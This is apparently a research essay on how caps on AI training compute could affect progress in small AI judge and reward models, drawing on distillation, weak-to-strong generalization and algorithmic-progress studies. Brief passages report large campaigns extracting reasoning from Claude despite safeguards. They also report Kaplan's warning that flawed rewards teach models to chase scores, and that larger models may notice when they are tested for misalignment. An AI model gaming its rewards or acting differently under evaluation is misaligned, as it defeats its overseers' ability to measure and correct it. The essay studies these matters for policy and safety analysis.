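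Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened access in 2026. Anthropic had found that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, Hindustan Times reports. In October it announced that new safeguards had reduced the amount of reasoning distillers extracted in such campaigns by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

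These figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure how much data got out, not how much worse the resulting student models were. Anthropic also doubts that the new measures will work permanently. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, and that governments may need broader policies.

The limits focus on reasoning because Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's thinking the most valuable data for distillers, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports. That is plausible for a student that has to learn to write software or solve long problems, but a judge can be trained without the teacher's reasoning. The Skywork reward models learned only which of two answers was better, and the 1.7-billion-parameter rubric judges learned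 from GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts. A teacher's reasoning can improve its verdicts even if the student never sees it, so hiding the reasoning does not make the labels worse.

The evidence suggests that even judge models that explain themselves can be trained without a teacher's explanations. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained code-running judges with and without such explanations, and those trained without them matched the others. Developers who still want written reasoning from a teacher can get it from open models such as DeepSeek-R1.

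Judge training also needs far less data than general distillation. In one of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February, the Chinese company MiniMax used over 13 million exchanges to target coding and the use of software tools. By comparison, Xu, Chen and colleagues kept roughly 10,000 teacher verdicts.

Hidden reasoning is probably a minor obstacle to authorized judge training. Contract terms and the withdrawal of a model could matter more, because they apply even when the teacher gives only one-word verdicts. A developer who collected verdicts from a closed model with permission can still use them after the company retires the model.

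### Teachers that stay inside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models back for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk added two months to its estimate of the American lead over China to account for this delay, a figure that was its author's personal estimate.

A cap on training would not stop a company from distilling judges from a model it has never released. The best evaluators might then improve only inside a few companies. Outsiders would get a one-time benefit if the companies released their unreleased models after the cap began, because better teachers would become available without any new training. If the two-month figure is right, that benefit would be small.

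Rules on release could have the opposite effect. If the law made companies hold models back longer for safety tests, outside developers would have to use older teachers even though frontier training continued. Epoch AI notes that a company can also offer its best model to selected customers. Such access may matter more than the cap itself to independent auditors and academic researchers, who need evaluators that the tested company didn't build.

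### Getting more from the same teacher

A teacher model can produce better labels without further training. The large models that labelled Skywork's data were far more accurate when their prompts included human guidance and similar human-labelled examples. Reasoning for longer and averaging scores can also help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on millions of pairs in 2025, but the cost of using frontier models is falling very fast, according to Semafor. Labelling on that scale could become affordable during a cap on training compute, and the cap wouldn't restrict it.

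Collecting more labels of the same quality from the same teacher helps much less. The formula of Aouad and colleagues implies that going from 26 million pairs to 260 million would raise the ceiling on quality by only about 7%. Filtering out wrong labels is a better use of the money.

Combining frontier teachers has a similar limit, because they make many of the same mistakes. A distilled model can gain more from teachers with different specialities, like the three small ones in *RM-OPD*, and developers could keep making such teachers under any of the proposed caps on training runs.

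### How a student can pass its teacher

Copying a teacher doesn't always mean copying its mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels pairs of a certain kind correctly 80% of the time and its errors are random. A reward model trained on many such pairs reaches the lowest Bradley–Terry loss when it gives the better answer an 80% chance of winning, which requires a gap in scores of

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39.$$

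The gap is smaller than it would be with perfect labels, but it has the right sign, so the student ranks all of these pairs correctly even though a fifth of its labels were wrong. If a label is right with probability $q$, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $1/(2q-1)^2$. The student therefore needs about 2.8 times as many labels at 80% accuracy as it would with perfect labels, and about 25 times as many at 60%.

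Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel in this way. If the teacher is wrong whenever the worse answer is longer, the student learns to prefer length. Different models' mistakes overlap strongly, which suggests that many errors follow patterns, so a student is unlikely to gain anything close to the ideal amount.

Skywork's small judge beat two of the models that had labelled its data. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model, averaged about 15 points more over seven benchmarks than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were both in the first labelling group. The comparison makes the student look stronger relative to its teachers than it was, because stronger models joined the group later and people supplied gold labels throughout. The student beat each of the two models working alone, which is easier than beating the whole labelling process.

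A judge can also outperform its teacher without human labels, if developers construct pairs with a known answer. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) did this at Meta in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They had a language model answer a question, then write a slightly different question and answer that one. The second answer is usually well written but a poor reply to the original question, so the researchers knew which answer should win. Llama 3 70B then wrote judgments of the pairs, and the researchers trained it on the ones that reached the right verdict. They repeated the process with the improved model, and its RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. No larger teacher supplied the verdicts, although a 70-billion-parameter judge isn't small and RewardBench scores predict other results poorly.

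Reinforcement learning on known solutions replaces the teacher's verdicts completely with an answer key. For tasks without an answer key, users' choices could serve a similar purpose. Dwarkesh (2025), in *What I learned this week*, describes how a company that sells a coding tool built on someone else's model could save the version of the code that each user finally accepted, then reward its own model for producing such code directly. The company's model might end up better than the one underneath the tool, though Dwarkesh offers no measurements. The same records could also train a judge to prefer the accepted version to the rejected drafts, but users sometimes accept code with faults they haven't noticed.

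### Weak teachers and stronger students

If small base models kept improving during a long cap, some would eventually become more capable than the old models labelling their data. OpenAI researchers had studied this situation for another reason: people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it recovered:

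$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

Students usually beat their teachers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and what it could reach with correct labels. On language tasks, when the size difference was largest and a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, simple fine-tuning recovered about a quarter of the gap. Adding a loss term that favored the student's own confident predictions over the teacher's labels raised this to nearly 80%.

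Results were worst for reward modelling, where the students learned to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the answers, without labels, helped but still left most of the gap. A small reward model has to learn exactly this kind of preference judgement, so the high figures for other language tasks are a poor guide to how well evaluators would do.

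Later theory helps to explain when a student improves on its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) analysed an idealized case in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The student predicts a number, its possible predictions form a convex set that includes the correct ones, and training finds the member of that set closest to the teacher's labels. Then

$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between them},$$

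where all three are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. A student that reproduces the teacher perfectly gains nothing. The result depends on the student being able to represent the right answer, which a small judge may not be if the answer turns on a legal rule it has never encountered.

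Developers can also train a judge on questions that are easy to label well and use it on harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human-supervised solutions to the easier levels of the MATH benchmark and found that these models could still pick out good solutions at the harder levels. Mathematics suits the method because hard problems reuse many steps from easy ones. The method may not carry over to subjects in which hard questions require different facts.

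### What Chinese developers' dependence suggests

Chinese AI companies offer the best available evidence on how developers fare when they rely on someone else's frontier models. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 their best models have trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without American models and ideas to follow.

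That estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP started from the leading American companies' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power. It calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It then used evidence such as the DeepSeek-R1 students to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk in effect adds those 6.5 months to the observed gap of seven months.

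The numbers are reasonably consistent. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so a 13-month lag implies about 3.25 months per doubling. Recovering 6.5 months is then worth two doublings, or four times the compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation makes training several times more efficient. IFP's figures also leave a lag of 6.5 months, the same as in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

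But this agreement is weaker support than it appears, because if distillation explains the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5, then Chinese researchers' own efficiency gains explain none of it, and neither do the training data and ideas that also reach them from the United States. ChinaTalk's author thinks these other American contributions matter, which would make the full dependence larger than 6.5 months. The Straits Times reports that people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data, whereas a US official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed.

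The observed gap between Chinese and American models is also uncertain. Most estimates compare release dates, and American companies tend to hold models back longer before release. Models also come out at irregular intervals, so the gap can jump by months in a day, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The usual figure measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. It doesn't predict how long the follower would take to catch up, which is what matters if the leader stops. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for decisions about pacing, analysts should separate homegrown capabilities from those derived from the United States and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

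These estimates are all for general models, which have to write, code, reason and remember facts. Judges need a narrower set of skills, and distillation saves more compute on narrow skills than on broad ones. A teacher could therefore be more valuable to a judge's developer, because the judge learns so much from each verdict. It could also be less necessary, because gold labels can cover a narrow task. The estimates don't show which effect is larger.

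IFP's calculation suggests that a developer without access to American models would be delayed by several months but would keep improving as its compute grew. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result, according to Hindustan Times.

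Other developers value new teachers. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A cap would take away upgrades like this, but not the models MiniMax was already using.

### The case against relying on teachers

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, thinks developers should avoid distillation altogether. He told Semafor that the shortcut often leads to a dead end, because "you've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge". Microsoft builds its own models with "zero distillation". Frontier companies don't publish their training data, so a developer who copies their models' outputs can't know what those companies chose to emphasize. Zhang similarly objects that distillation can help a company catch up with the frontier but, he expects, not overtake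 it.

Semafor acknowledges that distillation can work well for small models with specific tasks, and expects distilled models to fall behind mainly across a wide range of uses. That weakness would matter less for a judge that checks only biomedical answers or computer-use records than for one meant to assess any answer on any subject. Specialized judges have so far failed to beat the best general models consistently across tasks.

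Suleyman's point about unknown priorities also applies to narrow judges. A small judge can inherit a hidden preference from its teacher, and checking the judge against that teacher won't reveal it. Developers can guard against this by testing the judge on gold labels produced without the teacher. Many such labels already exist in mathematics and programming. In medicine or law, experts would have to write many of them, and their time would be scarce with or without a cap.

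## Whether a cap would halt or redirect progress in evaluators

Evaluators improve when developers build them on better base models, train them as judges with new methods or better labels, or spend more inference-time compute on each verdict. Better base models also make better teachers. A cap on training compute would mostly block new base models, so its effect depends on how much those models contribute to progress in evaluators and whether the other two sources could make up for their absence.

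Judge training seems to matter at least as much as the base model, based on a rough comparison of RM-Bench scores. Of two reward models trained on the same pairs from base models of similar size, the one with the newer base scored about 10 points higher. Of two reward models with the same base, the one that Skywork trained on far more pairs scored about 15 points higher, although Skywork relied on frontier models to label many of those pairs.

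### What each type of cap would stop

| Type of cap | Better base models and teachers | Better judge training and data | More inference-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low FLOP ceiling with limits on research, as in MIRI's draft | Stops any that need more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, even some with 8 billion parameters | Allows it, but might restrict new methods | Allows it |
| FLOP ceiling of $10^{26}$ or more | Stops only the largest | Allows it | Allows it |
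| Limit on pretraining loss | Stops better frontier base models, but not further post-training of existing ones | Allows it | Allows it |
| Limit on the share of compute for capabilities | Slows all of them | Slows it for reward models that help train generators | Slows it for rewards, but probably not for safety tests |

Only the limit on shares affects all three sources, and it slows them but doesn't stop any. The slowdown could be modest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up much of its compute falls behind less than the size of the cut suggests.

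### Why effort would move to post-training

The best evidence for redirection comes from models that improved greatly while their pretraining loss barely changed. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for OpenAI's models.

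| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

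Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind o1 took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, an advanced science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would hardly have changed the score. Epoch points out that a rule based on total FLOP counts both uses equally, so a developer near the cap has a strong reason to choose post-training.

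These figures are for general models, but the difference carried over to judging. On the three benchmarks that Xu, Zhou and colleagues used, o1 scored 29 points higher on average than GPT-4o. Part of that difference comes from inference-time compute, because o1 reasons at length before each verdict. The benchmarks also favour models that reason well, so the gain might be smaller for judging legal knowledge or writing style.

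Kaplan warns that capping only pretraining could push developers further towards reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He adds that Anthropic's larger pretrained models have done better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But larger models may also be better at noticing they are being tested, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

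A shift towards reinforcement learning would raise demand for evaluators, since every reinforcement learning run needs a source of rewards. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A company that can't train a larger base model would have good reason to put more people and money into its evaluators.

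A more theoretical argument comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Economists often model AI capability $C$ as the product of algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

$$C = A \cdot T \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

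Suppose $T$ is fixed at 10 and researchers double $A$ from 10 to 20. Capability doubles from 100 to 200 under the first formula but stays at 100 under the second. If the second formula is closer to the truth, a cap on compute would eventually stop algorithmic progress from raising capability.

Companies kept paying for larger training runs, and that may be the only reason researchers found algorithms that suit them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a lasting cap, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Developers of small judges already work this way, so a cap would not force them to change.

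### What small judges inherit from their base models

The argument that a cap would slow progress assumes that post-training mostly draws out abilities a base model already has, a view Pachocki takes in his post for OpenAI. GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, similarly argues that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If Pachocki is right, gains from post-training will shrink until someone trains a better base model.

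OpenAI's loss curve fits both views. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi takes it to show that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, almost three years later. Loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, and Pachocki links OpenAI's recent mathematics results to that fall. So post-training can drive progress for years, but some of the most impressive abilities arrived only after pretraining improved.

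The evidence of inheritance in small judges is strongest where verdicts depend on facts. On the Chinese law test, small judges seemed to lack knowledge more than judging skill, and general judge training did little to close the gap. A developer under a cap could supply that knowledge through reference answers or a searchable library of statutes, though each verdict would cost more. Inheritance matters less in computer use, where training on suitable examples closed much of the gap.

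### Whether better algorithms need larger experiments

A cap could also slow the search for better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. Together, the ones they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network standard before 2017.

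Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, at several scales. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to a 2023 training run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. This switch and a better balance between model size and training data, whose benefits both depend on scale, accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured logarithmically.

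They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Without large runs, developers could not use the most valuable innovations and might not recognize them, because these can look unremarkable in small experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly finds that the improvements that matter most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

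This argument is weaker for small judges than for frontier models. The experiments covered only pretraining, and the largest model had 29 million parameters. Ho notes that the results for large models rest on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The base models of small judges are still large enough to benefit from the Transformer's advantage at scale. Alibaba, for example, used about 130 times as much compute to pretrain Qwen3-8B as was used for the 2023 run in the extrapolation.

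New ways of training judges don't seem to need large experiments either. EIS-GRPO and Skywork's curation method were tested on evaluators with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although Skywork also needed large models for labelling.

The pace of algorithmic progress matters more for new base models under a low ceiling. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay fixed. MIRI's team assumes a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. After two years, a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would be worth

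| Yearly improvement | Equivalent compute after two years |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 3-fold | $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| 10-fold | $10^{26}$ FLOP |

At the lowest rate, small base models would improve slowly under a strict cap, but at the highest rate a developer could get the equivalent of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run while staying within the cap. The highest estimate probably overstates progress under a cap, because it comes from years when compute was growing and small models could learn from ever better teachers.

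### Whether scarcity would make researchers more inventive

Ho writes for Epoch AI that a shortage of compute is more likely to slow a laboratory's innovation than to speed it up, though some people expect it to force researchers to innovate. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Companies with plenty of compute developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, and they can also pay more for the best researchers.

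DeepSeek, which had far less compute than OpenAI, developed GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that several teams have since used or adapted to train small judges. This shows that a useful method for judges can come from outside the richest companies, though one example can't show that having less compute helps.

Ho also compares companies with different amounts of total compute, but a cap on single runs would leave each company's total unchanged. A company barred from a $10^{27}$ FLOP run could use the same compute for 10,000 experiments of $10^{23}$ FLOP each. His argument applies better to a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities, because that would reduce the number of experiments.

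Much of the recent progress may have come from better data, which a cap would restrict less. Ho observes that AI capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than innovations that depend on scale do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, filtering pretraining data seems to bring a one-time gain, while developers may be able to keep producing more post-training data and automate some of that work. Evaluators stand to benefit from better data, since data quality mattered far more than quantity for Skywork's reward models.

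### Limits on research and on pretraining loss

Restrictions on research could close off some of these alternatives. MIRI's draft, for example, might block new ways of training reward models. Other proposals would probably have less effect. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. But they treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which would include training almost any small judge. The large reinforcement-learning runs that use the judge's scores would presumably still count as capabilities work.

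Companies can also restrict how they use their newest models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Anthropic also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies. Either rule would briefly delay the use of a new teacher to label data for reward models, but a company could label data for a safety monitor immediately.

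The AI Futures Project supports a limit on pretraining loss but prefers other ways of pacing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They warn that a company could game the measure. For example, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. They also think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

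Larsen and colleagues' other main concern is *overhang*, the build-up of discoveries that companies can't yet use. If the limit were lifted or broken, a company could apply them all at once and quickly catch up with the earlier trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit algorithmic research on pretraining. They still favour the simple version, because the time gained may be worth the risk of faster progress later.

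They don't discuss evaluators, but overhang could leave judges further behind generators than steady progress would have. Judges do worse on answers from stronger generators, and generators' abilities could jump suddenly after a cap ended. Developers could prepare by collecting difficult new questions during the cap, but they couldn't collect the mistakes of models that don't exist yet.

### What it would take for progress to halt

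Progress could halt even though no proposal bans training small judges. If base models and teachers stopped improving, the other two sources of progress might run out, because more labels of the same kind and more votes per verdict both bring sharply diminishing returns. Automated research may not help much either. Cunningham and colleagues report that when METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

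These limits apply to doing more of the same, so better filtering or new methods could still raise accuracy. Many professional subjects have few gold labels, so judges there have hardly begun to use this second source of improvement. A complete halt seems likely only in a subject where labels are already plentiful, methods have stopped improving, and a low cap blocks better base models. A lasting slowdown under a strict cap is much easier to imagine.

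### Measuring the gap between small and frontier judges

A forecast needs a quantity that someone can measure. One candidate is the gap between the best frontier judge and the best judge with fewer than 10 billion parameters:

$$G = A_{\text{frontier}} - A_{\text{small}}$$

Here $A$ is consistent accuracy on a newly made, human-labelled test, which means a judge must choose correctly with the two responses shown in either order. Small judges must have downloadable weights. The nearest existing measure covers general models. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have averaged 8 points below the best closed ones on its capability index since January 2026. An index point isn't a percentage point of accuracy, so that figure can't serve as a forecast for judges.

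The test needs to be fairly large. Suppose the frontier judge alone is right on a share $b$ of the pairs and the small judge alone on a share $c$. The standard error of the gap on $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b$ is 14% and $c$ is 6%, the gap is 8 points. With 2,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points. With 350 pairs, the size of JudgeBench, it is 4.6 points, which is too wide to tell a gap of 8 from one of 5.

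An independent organiser could have experts write 5,000 pairs in the second half of 2027, divided equally between checkable reasoning, professional knowledge and open-ended writing. Three people would label each pair without seeing any model's verdict. Senior reviewers would settle disagreements, since dropping the disputed pairs would make the test too easy. The organiser would use 2,000 randomly chosen pairs in January 2028 and another 2,000 in January 2030. Each time, the organiser would use 500 of the remaining pairs to select the best judges, because selecting them on the main test would favour judges that scored well by luck.

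To prevent contamination, the writers would not use published questions, and the organiser would keep the pool offline. The organiser would run small judges on its own machines and query frontier judges only under contracts that forbid companies from storing the questions. Judges would not be allowed to search the web, and the organiser would never reuse a pair after a test. Both tests would draw on the same pool, so the second would not be harder just because generators had improved.

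### Three conditional questions

Each question has three versions, one for each condition:

- *Strict cap:* from 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2029, binding rules in the United States and China forbid new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP.
- *Loose cap:* the same, but with a ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP.
- *No cap:* neither country forbids training runs of any size in that period. Rules that only trigger duties do not count as caps.

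If none of these conditions holds, the questions are void. Otherwise, the January 2030 test settles them:

1. Will the best judge under 10 billion parameters score at least 6 points higher than the best such judge of January 2028?
2. Will the gap $G$ be 8 points or less?
3. Will the best evaluator of any size score at least 4 points higher than the best of January 2028?

To answer the first question, the organiser should rerun the 2028 winner on the 2030 pairs, which is possible because its weights are downloadable. The company that runs the best frontier judge of 2028 may have retired it by then. If so, the organiser would have to compare scores from two different sets of pairs, which would make the result somewhat less certain.

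The second question can't stand alone, because the gap can shrink when small judges improve or when frontier judges stop improving.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose that in January 2028 the best frontier judge scores 86% and the best small judge 76%, a gap of 10 points. A forecaster estimates how many points each source will add per year. Assume that the strict cap comes with limits on research and post-training like those in MIRI's draft.

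| Illustrative estimate | No cap | Loose cap | Strict cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge: better base models and teachers, per year | 2.0 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Small judge: better training and data, per year | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Small judge: inference-time compute, per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Small judge's score in 2030** | **84%** | **84.5%** | **80.5%** |
| Frontier judge: better base models, per year | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
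| Frontier judge: better post-training, per year | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Frontier judge: inference-time compute, per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Frontier judge's score in 2030** | **93%** | **91.5%** | **87.5%** |
| **Gap in 2030** | **9 points** | **7 points** | **7 points** |

Under the loose cap, developers put more effort into judge training, which slightly more than makes up for weaker teachers. Under the strict cap, limits on research cancel out the extra effort.

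We can turn these estimates into probabilities by assuming that the forecaster's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. Under the strict cap, the small judge should gain 4.5 points in two years, which is 1.5 points, or half a standard deviation, below the threshold of 6. Its chance of reaching the threshold is then 31%.

| Illustrative probability | No cap | Loose cap | Strict cap |
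|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge gains at least 6 points | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| Gap is 8 points or less | 37% | 63% | 63% |
| Best evaluator of any size gains at least 4 points | 84% | 69% | 20% |

The forecast for the gap is the same under both caps, but the forecasts for progress are very different. The best evaluator improves at about four fifths of its uncapped pace under the loose cap and about one fifth under the strict cap. Small judges keep getting better under the strict cap, but their gains reduce the compute needed for good judging without raising the best accuracy available, because the frontier judge is still more accurate.

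Small judges would raise that accuracy only after they overtook frontier judges, which they would do sooner in some subjects than in others. At the strict cap's illustrative rates, a small judge gains 1.5 points a year on the frontier. Closing the 3.6-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and OS-Shepherd-9B on computer-use records would take about two and a half years. In Chinese law, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the Qwen-based Skywork model is 8.7 points and would take almost six years to close.

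The forecast under a strict cap is sensitive to the disputed assumptions. If researchers found algorithms suited to small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest they might, better base models and teachers could add 1 point a year to the small judge instead of 0.25. The chance of a 6-point gain would then rise from 31% to 50%. If restrictions on research instead reduced what judge training adds from 1.5 points a year to 0.5, the chance would fall to 12%.

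The difference between two conditional forecasts may not be the effect of the cap. Governments might adopt a strict cap only after AI had advanced unexpectedly fast, and judges might have improved quickly for the same reasons. Measuring the starting scores in January 2028 removes progress made before the cap, but not differences in how fast judges were already improving. Forecasters who want to isolate the cap's effect should also estimate how judges would have improved under the same conditions without the cap.
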